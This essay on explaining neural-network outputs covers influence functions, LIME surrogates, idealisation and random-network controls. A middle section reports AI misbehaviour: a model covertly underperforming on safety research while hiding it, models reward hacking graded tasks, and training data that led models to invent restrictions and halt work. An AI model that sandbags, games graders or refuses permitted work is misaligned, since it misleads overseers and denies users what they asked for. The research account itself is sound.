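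The timing of the penalty's removal had more surprising effects. At around 6,000 steps, the penalised model began to improve by some other strategy. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before this, the specialised heads formed even faster than usual, and the model did slightly better than the ordinary one, although this advantage faded with longer training. If they lifted it long after, the heads never formed in the usual abrupt way. Lifting it in the middle of the change produced the worst models. The researchers could not have learned this by examining only the finished weights.

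The penalty is a less precise intervention than overwriting one activation in a finished network. A word's grammatical neighbours often carry information about it, so the model may have lost useful information as well as its specialised heads. Chen and colleagues also found that, across random seeds, models with more of this attention were not better at grammar. Their results help answer the origin question of how models like BERT come to handle grammar, and why this happens when it does during training. They don't explain why a finished model preferred one particular sentence to another.

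### Neurons left over from early training

Training can also explain why a network has parts that it hardly uses. Image classifiers contain units that respond mainly to one class of image. If μ₁ is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ₂ is its average for all the others, its selectivity is

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

which is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Selective units are tempting to interpret because each seems to stand for something recognisable. But in the early and middle layers of a trained network, removing the most selective units does less damage than removing units at random.

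In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks have class-selective neurons at all. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers without disappearing. Removing the selective neurons also did more damage during this early phase than later, though the effect was unclear in one part of the network.

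Ranadive and colleagues then added a penalty for selectivity in those layers. A network penalised from the start was less accurate throughout training, but one penalised only after the first five epochs did almost as well as one trained without the penalty. Later tests showed that waiting just one epoch was enough. The researchers conclude that the selective units in a finished network are mostly left over from an earlier phase of training in which they were useful.

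The researchers don't know why the units are useful early in training. They suspect that a new network behaves almost like a simple weighted sum, so later layers can pass on crude signals about the class from earlier ones. When they lifted an early penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered from the damage over the next 20 or more.

If an engineer asks why a trained classifier contains a selective unit in a middle layer, the early phase of training is a good answer. But if someone asks why the classifier gave a photograph a certain label, neither the unit nor its history is likely to help much, because the finished network depends little on selective units in its middle layers. (In the last layers, selective units remain important throughout training.) Saphra warned about such vestigial parts, and this case supports her advice to look at training before assigning a purpose to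 a unit.

### Different seeds, different behaviour

Saphra found that text classifiers that differ only in their random seeds can form clusters that handle new text differently. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Zhao and others that found similar clusters among models near the point where an ability first emerges. Qin and colleagues varied the grammatical complexity of the training text and found that this determined whether models learned the underlying rules or superficial shortcuts.

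Suppose two networks differ only in their training seeds, 17 and 18, and only the first calls the husky a wolf. The seed made the difference, and citing it satisfies the test of contrast, because the first network would have behaved like the second if its seed had been 18. But this is a very poor explanation, because we can't use it to predict what a network with seed 19 would do. A better explanation would identify what the seed changed, such as which of two strategies the network learned first, and how that affected the rest of its training.

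Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and compared their attention patterns with their behaviour on unfamiliar data. Certain patterns correlated with certain behaviours. Someone who found one of these patterns in a new model could therefore predict how that model would behave, whatever its random seed.

### Which training examples were responsible

Instead of changing the whole mixture of data, investigators often want to know which individual examples led to an output. Retraining a large network once for every example would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effects by training data attribution. *Influence functions*, a method from statistics, estimate how an output f would change if one example z had been absent:

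Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) contains the slope of the loss on z with respect to each weight, so it measures how hard z pushes on each weight at the end of training. The gradient ∇f measures how much each weight affects the output. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves around the final weights. The inverse of H converts a push into a movement. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, removing even a small push lets the weights move a long way.

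Suppose f is the score of the short-muzzled husky on snow, and z is one of the 28 training pictures that show the same combination of features with the label "husky". The classifier gives z a "wolf" probability of 0.911, and the correct label, "husky", is coded as 0, so the loss on z has a slope of 0.911 with respect to both the snow weight and the bias. According to the formula, removing z would raise the score by 0.0301. Retraining without z raises it by 0.0305. In both cases, the probability of "wolf" rises from 0.911 to 0.914.

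The formula gives these estimates for four of the eight kinds of training picture:

| Picture removed | Number in the training set | Change in the husky's score |
|---|---|---|
| Short-muzzled husky, snow | 28 | +0.030 |
| Long-muzzled husky, snow | 12 | +0.013 |
| Short-muzzled wolf, no snow | 12 | −0.013 |
| Short-muzzled wolf, snow | 288 | −0.003 |

So the individual pictures that contributed most to the output "wolf" show wolves that are *not* on snow. The classifier gets these pictures badly wrong, so each one raises the bias a lot, which raises every score. It gets most wolves on snow right, so each of those has only a small effect. But together, the 288 short-muzzled wolves on snow have about five times as much effect as the 12 off it. Someone who looked only at the top of the ranking would probably not guess that the classifier relies on snow.

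The estimates for groups are rough. Added together, the estimates for the 28 short-muzzled huskies on snow suggest that removing them all would raise the score by 0.84, but retraining without them raises it by 1.47. For the snow classifier, the proportion of each animal's pictures that show snow explains the output better than any list of individual pictures does.

Large networks add further difficulties. Their loss may have no single lowest point near the final weights, and H has as many rows and columns as the network has weights. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers several responses, including approximations to H and methods that retrain the network or use the course of the training run. It also covers a much simpler method, searching the training data for passages that match the output word for word.

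An investigator who finds a match of this kind still has to establish that the language model's output depended on the matching document, however directly the match seems to explain the passage. True memorisation requires substantial repetition. Biderman and colleagues report that when a model seems to have memorised a text it saw only once, it has often reconstructed a template or a frequent pattern. In that case, the model might have written the same words without that document.

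### Two questions about one example

Biderman and colleagues point out that data attribution methods do not all estimate the same thing. Some estimate what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again without a given example. Others keep the actual training run fixed and estimate how the example affected the particular model that run produced. The results can differ because examples that come later in training tend to have more influence.

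The order of the pictures doesn't affect the snow classifier, because it uses all 2,000 at every step. But suppose a similar unit learns from only two pictures, one at a time, with a learning rate of 1. One shows a wolf and the other a husky, both short-muzzled and on snow. All the weights start at zero, so both pictures initially score 0.

If the wolf comes first, it raises the score to 1 and the husky then lowers it to −0.46, so the unit labels short-muzzled animals on snow "husky". If the husky comes first, it lowers the score to −1 and the wolf then raises it to 0.46, so the unit labels the same animals "wolf".

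Without the husky picture, the score would have been 1 in both runs. The picture therefore lowered the score by 1.46 in the first run and 0.54 in the second, an average of 1 over the two orders.

Explaining why this particular unit labels animals as it does requires the figure for the run that produced it. A developer deciding whether to keep the husky picture for future training runs needs the average. Both figures are correct, but Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions.

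### How far a bad lesson spreads

Developers of language models have also changed training data to find out how training on a narrow task affects a model's general behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly in general, for example by suggesting that a bored user try taking expired medicines. In a follow-up, some of the researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

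In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different result. They trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model cheated and hacked on graded tasks. But it behaved no worse than the ordinary model in situations unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

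In each experiment, the training data explain why the model behaves worse than the version without the extra training. But "it learned from bad examples" doesn't explain why the bad behaviour spread widely in the model trained on insecure code but was limited to graded tasks in the Claude model. To explain the difference, researchers would have to find out what the models learned from the examples, which may require looking inside them.

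### An unexplained gap at OpenAI

The researchers in those experiments knew what they had changed in the training, but OpenAI had to trace an unexpected behaviour back to its origin. In November 2026 it reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some AI safety research without telling users. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company tested this. Researchers prepared pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one task look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

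These tests reveal a good deal about the finished model. The wording of the task mattered, and telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Like many language models, Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the researchers excluded every case in which this reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes Marcus Williams, who suggests that the model finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. This would partly answer the output question, although the doubts might only accompany the real cause.

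The origin of the behaviour was harder to establish. The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well, and grew to six points by the end. This shows when the behaviour developed, but not which of the many things that happen during that stage caused it. In certain tests, one of the automatic graders rated covert underperformance above both open refusal and complete work. This is a plausible explanation for the gap, but OpenAI could not establish that the grader caused it.

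The company also suspected a dataset from another stage of training, in which the model learned from example answers. Training on this dataset made models more likely to invent restrictions and to stop work on safety grounds, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone could account for Astra's behaviour. When the researchers then estimated how the dataset had changed the weights and subtracted that change from the finished model, the gap disappeared.

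This is not conclusive, because a change that removes a behaviour need not reverse what produced it. Lowering the snow classifier's bias from −4.03 to −7 makes it label the short-muzzled husky on snow correctly, but the mistake came from the large snow weight that the training pictures produced. To find out whether the dataset was responsible, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without it and see whether the gap still grew. Even then, the dataset might matter only in combination with the grader.

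OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning to help investigate how training contributes to them. Such records can show investigators which part of a run to examine or repeat. In Astra's case, they have narrowed the search to one stage of training and two possible causes, but have not shown which, if either, was responsible.

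## When a simplified picture still explains

A person can keep the snow classifier's three numbers in mind at once but not billions of weights, so any explanation of a large network that people can follow has to leave almost everything out. Many simplified explanations are also partly false, for example because they treat a network as a plain weighted sum. A simplified explanation can still explain an output, but only if the things it omits or distorts don't matter to the question.

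The rule "wolf if and only if there is snow" matches every label the snow classifier gives, so it is enough to explain why the husky got the label "wolf" rather than "husky".

The rule can't explain why a short-muzzled animal on snow gets a probability of 0.911 and a long-muzzled one 0.982, because it treats the two alike. Adding probabilities to the rule helps only a little. Wolves make up 96% of the snowy training pictures, so a snow-only model could give every animal on snow a probability of 0.96 and every other animal 0.04. These values are within 0.05 of the classifier's probabilities for all four kinds of picture, which is close enough for someone who wants to know roughly how confident the classifier is. But muzzle length still makes no difference in this model, so it gives the wrong answer to the question about the two animals.

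### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. It describes a gas whose molecules take up almost no space and don't attract one another. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, who defends such models, remarks that "There are no such molecules". A deliberate falsehood of this kind is an *idealisation*.

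A more accurate equation adds further terms:

PV / (nRT) = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

B and C depend on the temperature and on the forces between molecules. In a thin gas, n/V is small and the extra terms nearly vanish, so the forces make almost no difference to the pressure. Michael Strevens holds that a good explanation keeps only the factors that make a difference and may omit or misdescribe the rest. On his view, setting the forces to zero is an advantage of the ideal gas law, because it shows anyone who knows some physics that the forces don't matter. In a dense gas the forces matter, so scientists need a different equation.

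By Strevens's standard, an explanation of the snow classifier's labels can treat its muzzle weight as 0, since the muzzle never changes a label. Doing the same would be a mistake in an explanation of its probabilities.

Elgin and Angela Potochnik also accept falsehoods about factors that affect the outcome. Potochnik's example is a model of vampire bats, which feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood. The model treats this as a repeated game between two bats and shows that sharing with those who share benefits a bat in the long run. It assumes that bats reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. Sexual reproduction and limited numbers affect how real bats evolve, but including them would make the benefit of sharing harder to see. Some philosophers reply that only the true part of such a model, here the benefit of sharing, adds to understanding, and that the falsehoods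 are merely convenient. Both sides agree that the model has to be right about something the outcome depends on.

A convenient falsehood can do harm if it distorts the comparison people want to make. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. People wanted to compare farms with roads, but to save computing time, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. It therefore overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

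### LIME and the real huskies

The best-known simplified explanations of classifiers come from LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed for classifiers of any kind. LIME replaces the classifier with a *surrogate*, a much simpler model that imitates it near one particular input. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
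2. Make many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and run the classifier on each.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Find the weighted sum of a few patches that best predicts the classifier's probabilities.

The fourth step minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy z, π(z) is the weight of that copy, z′ lists which patches are visible, and g is the surrogate. The sum measures how badly the surrogate fits the classifier near the photograph. The user then sees the patches with the largest weights in the surrogate, often no more than ten.

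This procedure leaves out the less important patches, any interaction between patches, and how the classifier treats very different photographs. It also misses everything other than the presence or absence of a patch. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", whose behaviour no choice of patches could explain.

Suppose LIME can cover the snow, the muzzle, both or neither in a picture of a long-muzzled wolf on snow. If all four versions count equally, the surrogate for the snow classifier is

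probability = 0.018 + 0.894·snow + 0.071·muzzle.

Apart from rounding, the surrogate matches all four of the classifier's probabilities. But the classifier adds up a score and then applies the sigmoid, whereas the surrogate adds probabilities directly. If an engineer doubled the snow weight, the classifier would give the short-muzzled husky a probability of 0.9998. Doubling the surrogate's number for snow gives 1.8, which isn't a probability. So the surrogate, like the table of the four probabilities, is a poor guide to the effects of changes inside the network.

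Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's fidelity on classifiers simple enough that the words they used were known. They labelled book and DVD reviews, using at most ten words from each. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words a classifier had used.

They also explained a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the original test (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). Most people who saw explanations of both classifiers correctly chose the second as better. The explanations therefore helped people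 predict behaviour on new data, which is one of the tests for an answer to a why-question.

The animals in the snow classifier example come from another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, including a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". They then showed the students the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations.

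| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This was a large change in the right direction. All the students saw the pictures without explanations first, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Like a heat map, the patches couldn't show whether the classifier responded to snow or to any light background. This hardly matters for deciding whether to trust the classifier, because neither is a good sign of a wolf.

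### Must a simplified explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining models with surrogates at all. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful surrogate would make the original model unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect. Someone facing a particular decision can't tell whether the explanation they were given is one of these, so they can't trust it or the model.

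Rudin also objects to surrogates that match a model's predictions for the wrong reasons, like the explanation citing race that Zerilli called misleading but valuable. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that used race to approximate COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica then accused COMPAS of depending on race even among people with the same age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions".

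For the snow classifier, the rule "it outputs 'wolf' when the animal is a wolf" has the same fault. It matches the classifier's output on 96% of the training pictures, but once you know whether a picture contains snow, knowing whether the animal is a wolf doesn't help you predict the output.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, because an explanation of one output doesn't have to imitate the whole model. The statement that the classifier would have labelled this husky correctly on a lawn can be entirely true, even though it couldn't replace the classifier. Her worry that a tenth of explanations may be wrong, without our knowing which, is more serious, but people with access to the model can test an explanation by changing the input in the way it describes and seeing what happens.

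For decisions about bail or medical treatment, Rudin recommends models that are simple enough not to need a surrogate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped her team correct the data. Her advice is good where simple models perform as well as complex ones. But many developers think deep networks are clearly better at tasks such as image recognition and translation, and people will still want explanations of those networks.

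Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates by comparing them with the ideal gas law. He reconstructs the objection that surrogates probably don't provide much understanding because they compute something different from the original model and sometimes give different outputs. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but denies that this prevents understanding. The ideal gas law also misdescribes what molecules do and gives slightly wrong pressures, but students still learn something about gases from it.

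Fleisher treats three benefits as signs that a falsehood is an idealisation and not just an error. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to understand. It flags what doesn't matter, often with an obviously false value such as zero. It also directs attention to one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME's falsehoods have all three benefits. Greying out a patch flags it as unimportant, and considering only similar inputs directs attention to small changes, which are the ones a person refused a loan could realistically make.

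The comparison between surrogates and idealized scientific models is weakest when the simplification is supposed to flag what doesn't matter. Physicists know from independent evidence that the forces between molecules hardly matter in a thin gas, but when LIME greys out a patch of an image, the user can't tell from the picture whether the patch is unimportant or LIME has made a mistake. Fleisher admits that different methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that successful uses may be rare now. He claims only that surrogates can in principle provide understanding, and that people should judge them by the standards they apply to scientific models, such as predictive success.

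Sullivan asks what test would separate an idealisation from a deceptive explanation. She starts from Strevens's requirement and considers three rules:

- *Map*: the surrogate gives the same output as the model for every input.
- *Elimination*: removing the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves the model's output unchanged.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

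As an explanation of the labels, the snow rule passes both map and elimination. The species rule passes a probabilistic version of map with a threshold of 0.95, but it fails elimination because it treats the snow as irrelevant, and removing the snow changes the label. Elimination is therefore much better at catching the fault in surrogates like ProPublica's. It isn't enough by itself, since a surrogate that treated every feature as relevant would pass automatically, so Strevens also wants the explanation to contain as little as possible.

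LIME and a similar method, SHAP, fail the map criterion. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method of this type agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, but other researchers had built classifiers for which both methods failed to show the most important feature. She considers the prob criterion suitable for a developer looking for faults in a model, but a person who wants to know the actual reason for a decision needs more than the most probable one.

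Her test also covers what users see. The ideal gas law works partly because its users know where it is false. But people who receive an explanation of a loan decision usually don't know what the method left out, so the explanation can mislead them even if it passes the other tests.

### Simplified pictures of activations

LIME's surrogates approximate a model's input-output behaviour. Researchers also simplify what happens inside a network, which raises the same questions about what the simplification leaves out.

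An activation in a language model is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to picture, so researchers often plot each activation as a point in two dimensions. *Principal component analysis* does this by finding the directions in which the activations vary most and keeping only the top two. The usual measure of fidelity is the share of the total variance that these two directions preserve.

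A plot can preserve a high share of the variance without containing anything the network uses. Suppose the snow classifier had two more inputs, brightness and contrast, each unrelated to every other input and given a weight of 0. If each has a standard deviation of 50, its variance is 2,500, compared with 0.25 for snow and 0.25 for the muzzle. A two-dimensional plot would show brightness and contrast, preserving 99.99% of the variance but losing everything that affects the output. Such a plot can suggest what to investigate, but it explains an output only if someone shows that the output depends on the directions in the plot.

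Sparse autoencoders keep far more than two directions but use only a few at a time. A common version, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b.

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and z is a longer list of features. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the list b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖², the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction.

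The simplest measure of fidelity is the size of the difference between the original activation and the autoencoder's reconstruction. But errors of equal size can have very different effects. In the snow classifier, an error of 0.1 in the snow input changes the score by 0.64, while the same error in the muzzle input changes it by 0.17. Researchers therefore also replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The names researchers give the features are a further simplification, which neither measure tests.

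The substitute networks behind Anthropic's attribution graphs replace the model's blocks of ordinary units with sparse features that imitate what the blocks do, so that a researcher can trace how one feature affects the next. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add *error terms*, which make up the difference between the blocks' output and the features' output. With these terms, the substitute produces exactly the same output as the model for that prompt.

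This exact match is no evidence that the features explain the output. The snow-only model from the start of this section gives every animal on snow a score of 3.18, while the classifier gives 2.33 for a short muzzle and 4.03 for a long one. Error terms of −0.85 and +0.85 make the match perfect, but they contain the whole effect of the muzzle, without a label. A better measure of fidelity is how often the substitute agrees with the model when the error terms are left out, or how much of the influence on an output passes through those terms. The graphs also copy the attention patterns from the original run, so they can't explain why each attention head drew on particular earlier words. Researchers avoided these problems for one step when they swapped Texas for California in the model itself, because the result didn't depend on the substitute being accurate elsewhere.

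### Patterns in random networks

Even a faithful reconstruction may contain patterns that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Adebayo's tests checked saliency maps for this problem by randomising weights, and researchers have since run similar controls on other methods. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). The resulting features still seemed interpretable, and automatic interpretability measures did not separate the random transformers from trained ones.

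*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some were bound to give positive results by chance.

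Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result using a BERT model with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, found the principal components of its activations in each layer, and checked whether any correlated with how positive the reviews were. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove them, but other false findings are harder to remove. For example, a probe trained on the same random network predicted better than chance whether a review was positive.

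Their remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many random networks with the same layout. Suppose T is the score that an analysis gives the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and B is the number of random networks. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

estimates how easily a random network could have produced such a score. If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the customary threshold of 0.05, provided that none of them matches the trained network.

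Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three sets of probes:

| What the probes predicted | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive (BERT) | Much better in every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Where places are on the map (Pythia-160m) | Much better | Clearly better by the final layers |

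The map test randomised the later layers but kept the model's learned list of numbers for each word. These numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, so a good deal of the "map" was there before the model processed anything.

The control has a limited meaning, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges for parts of speech. Information about a word can survive random layers, so finding it there with a probe is not an error. Similarly, the features that an autoencoder finds in a random transformer may describe its activations correctly, but they cannot be attributed to what the later layers learned. This undermines some answers to the origin question more than it does answers to the output question, because a trained network may well use information already present in its input, as the snow classifier does.

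Some researchers would reply that better methods will solve these problems without new statistics. Méloux and colleagues answer that many improvements so far, such as limiting how complicated a probe can be or adding random baselines, are already statistical remedies. Others would judge methods by practical usefulness, but a method can seem useful on a benchmark without a random baseline. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

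Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to treat every explanation as a surrogate and to state which questions it is supposed to answer. They measure its error as

L(e) = the average of D(q, e) over the chosen questions,

where D(q, e) is the difference between the network's true answer to question q and the answer that explanation e gives. If the questions are about the snow classifier's labels, the snow-only model has an error of 0. If they are about its probabilities, the average error on the training pictures is 0.03. So no explanation has a single degree of fidelity, and a researcher who reports one number should say which questions it covers.

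### How much fidelity to give up

When several explanations fit equally well, as they did for the XOR network, it seems natural to prefer the simplest, but people measure simplicity in different ways. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. An explanation can be simple by one measure and complex by another. "Snow" is one thing, but for a classifier that works from pixels, a full description of what counts as snow might be very long.

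Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to make the exchange between simplicity and fidelity exact. They treat an explanation as a message that describes a model's behaviour, and divide the total length in two:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

A very short explanation needs many corrections, while a complete calculation needs none but is enormous. In Gauderis and colleagues' approach, the user first decides how much error is acceptable. The best explanation is then the least complex one within that limit, rather than the one with the smallest combined size of explanation and corrections.

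If the limit on error in the snow classifier's probabilities is 0.05, the snow-only model is acceptable, because its largest error is 0.049. If the limit is 0.01, the explanation has to include the muzzle. The right limit depends on whether the owner wants to know why the husky got a high score or why a long-muzzled animal would have got a slightly higher one.

Gauderis and colleagues also build on explanatory faithfulness, but apply the limit to each part of a model separately. They require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what every part it covers does. LIME's surrogate for the snow classifier matches all four probabilities but would fail this test, because nothing in it corresponds to the sigmoid.

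The proposal is still theoretical, and its main difficulty is measuring how complex an explanation is for a person. As a substitute, Gauderis and colleagues add the length of a formal description of the model's parts and connections to the effort of relating those parts to human concepts. They can calculate the length, but the effort varies with the reader. A shorter formal description may therefore be harder to understand, for instance if it replaces several familiar features with one that has no name.
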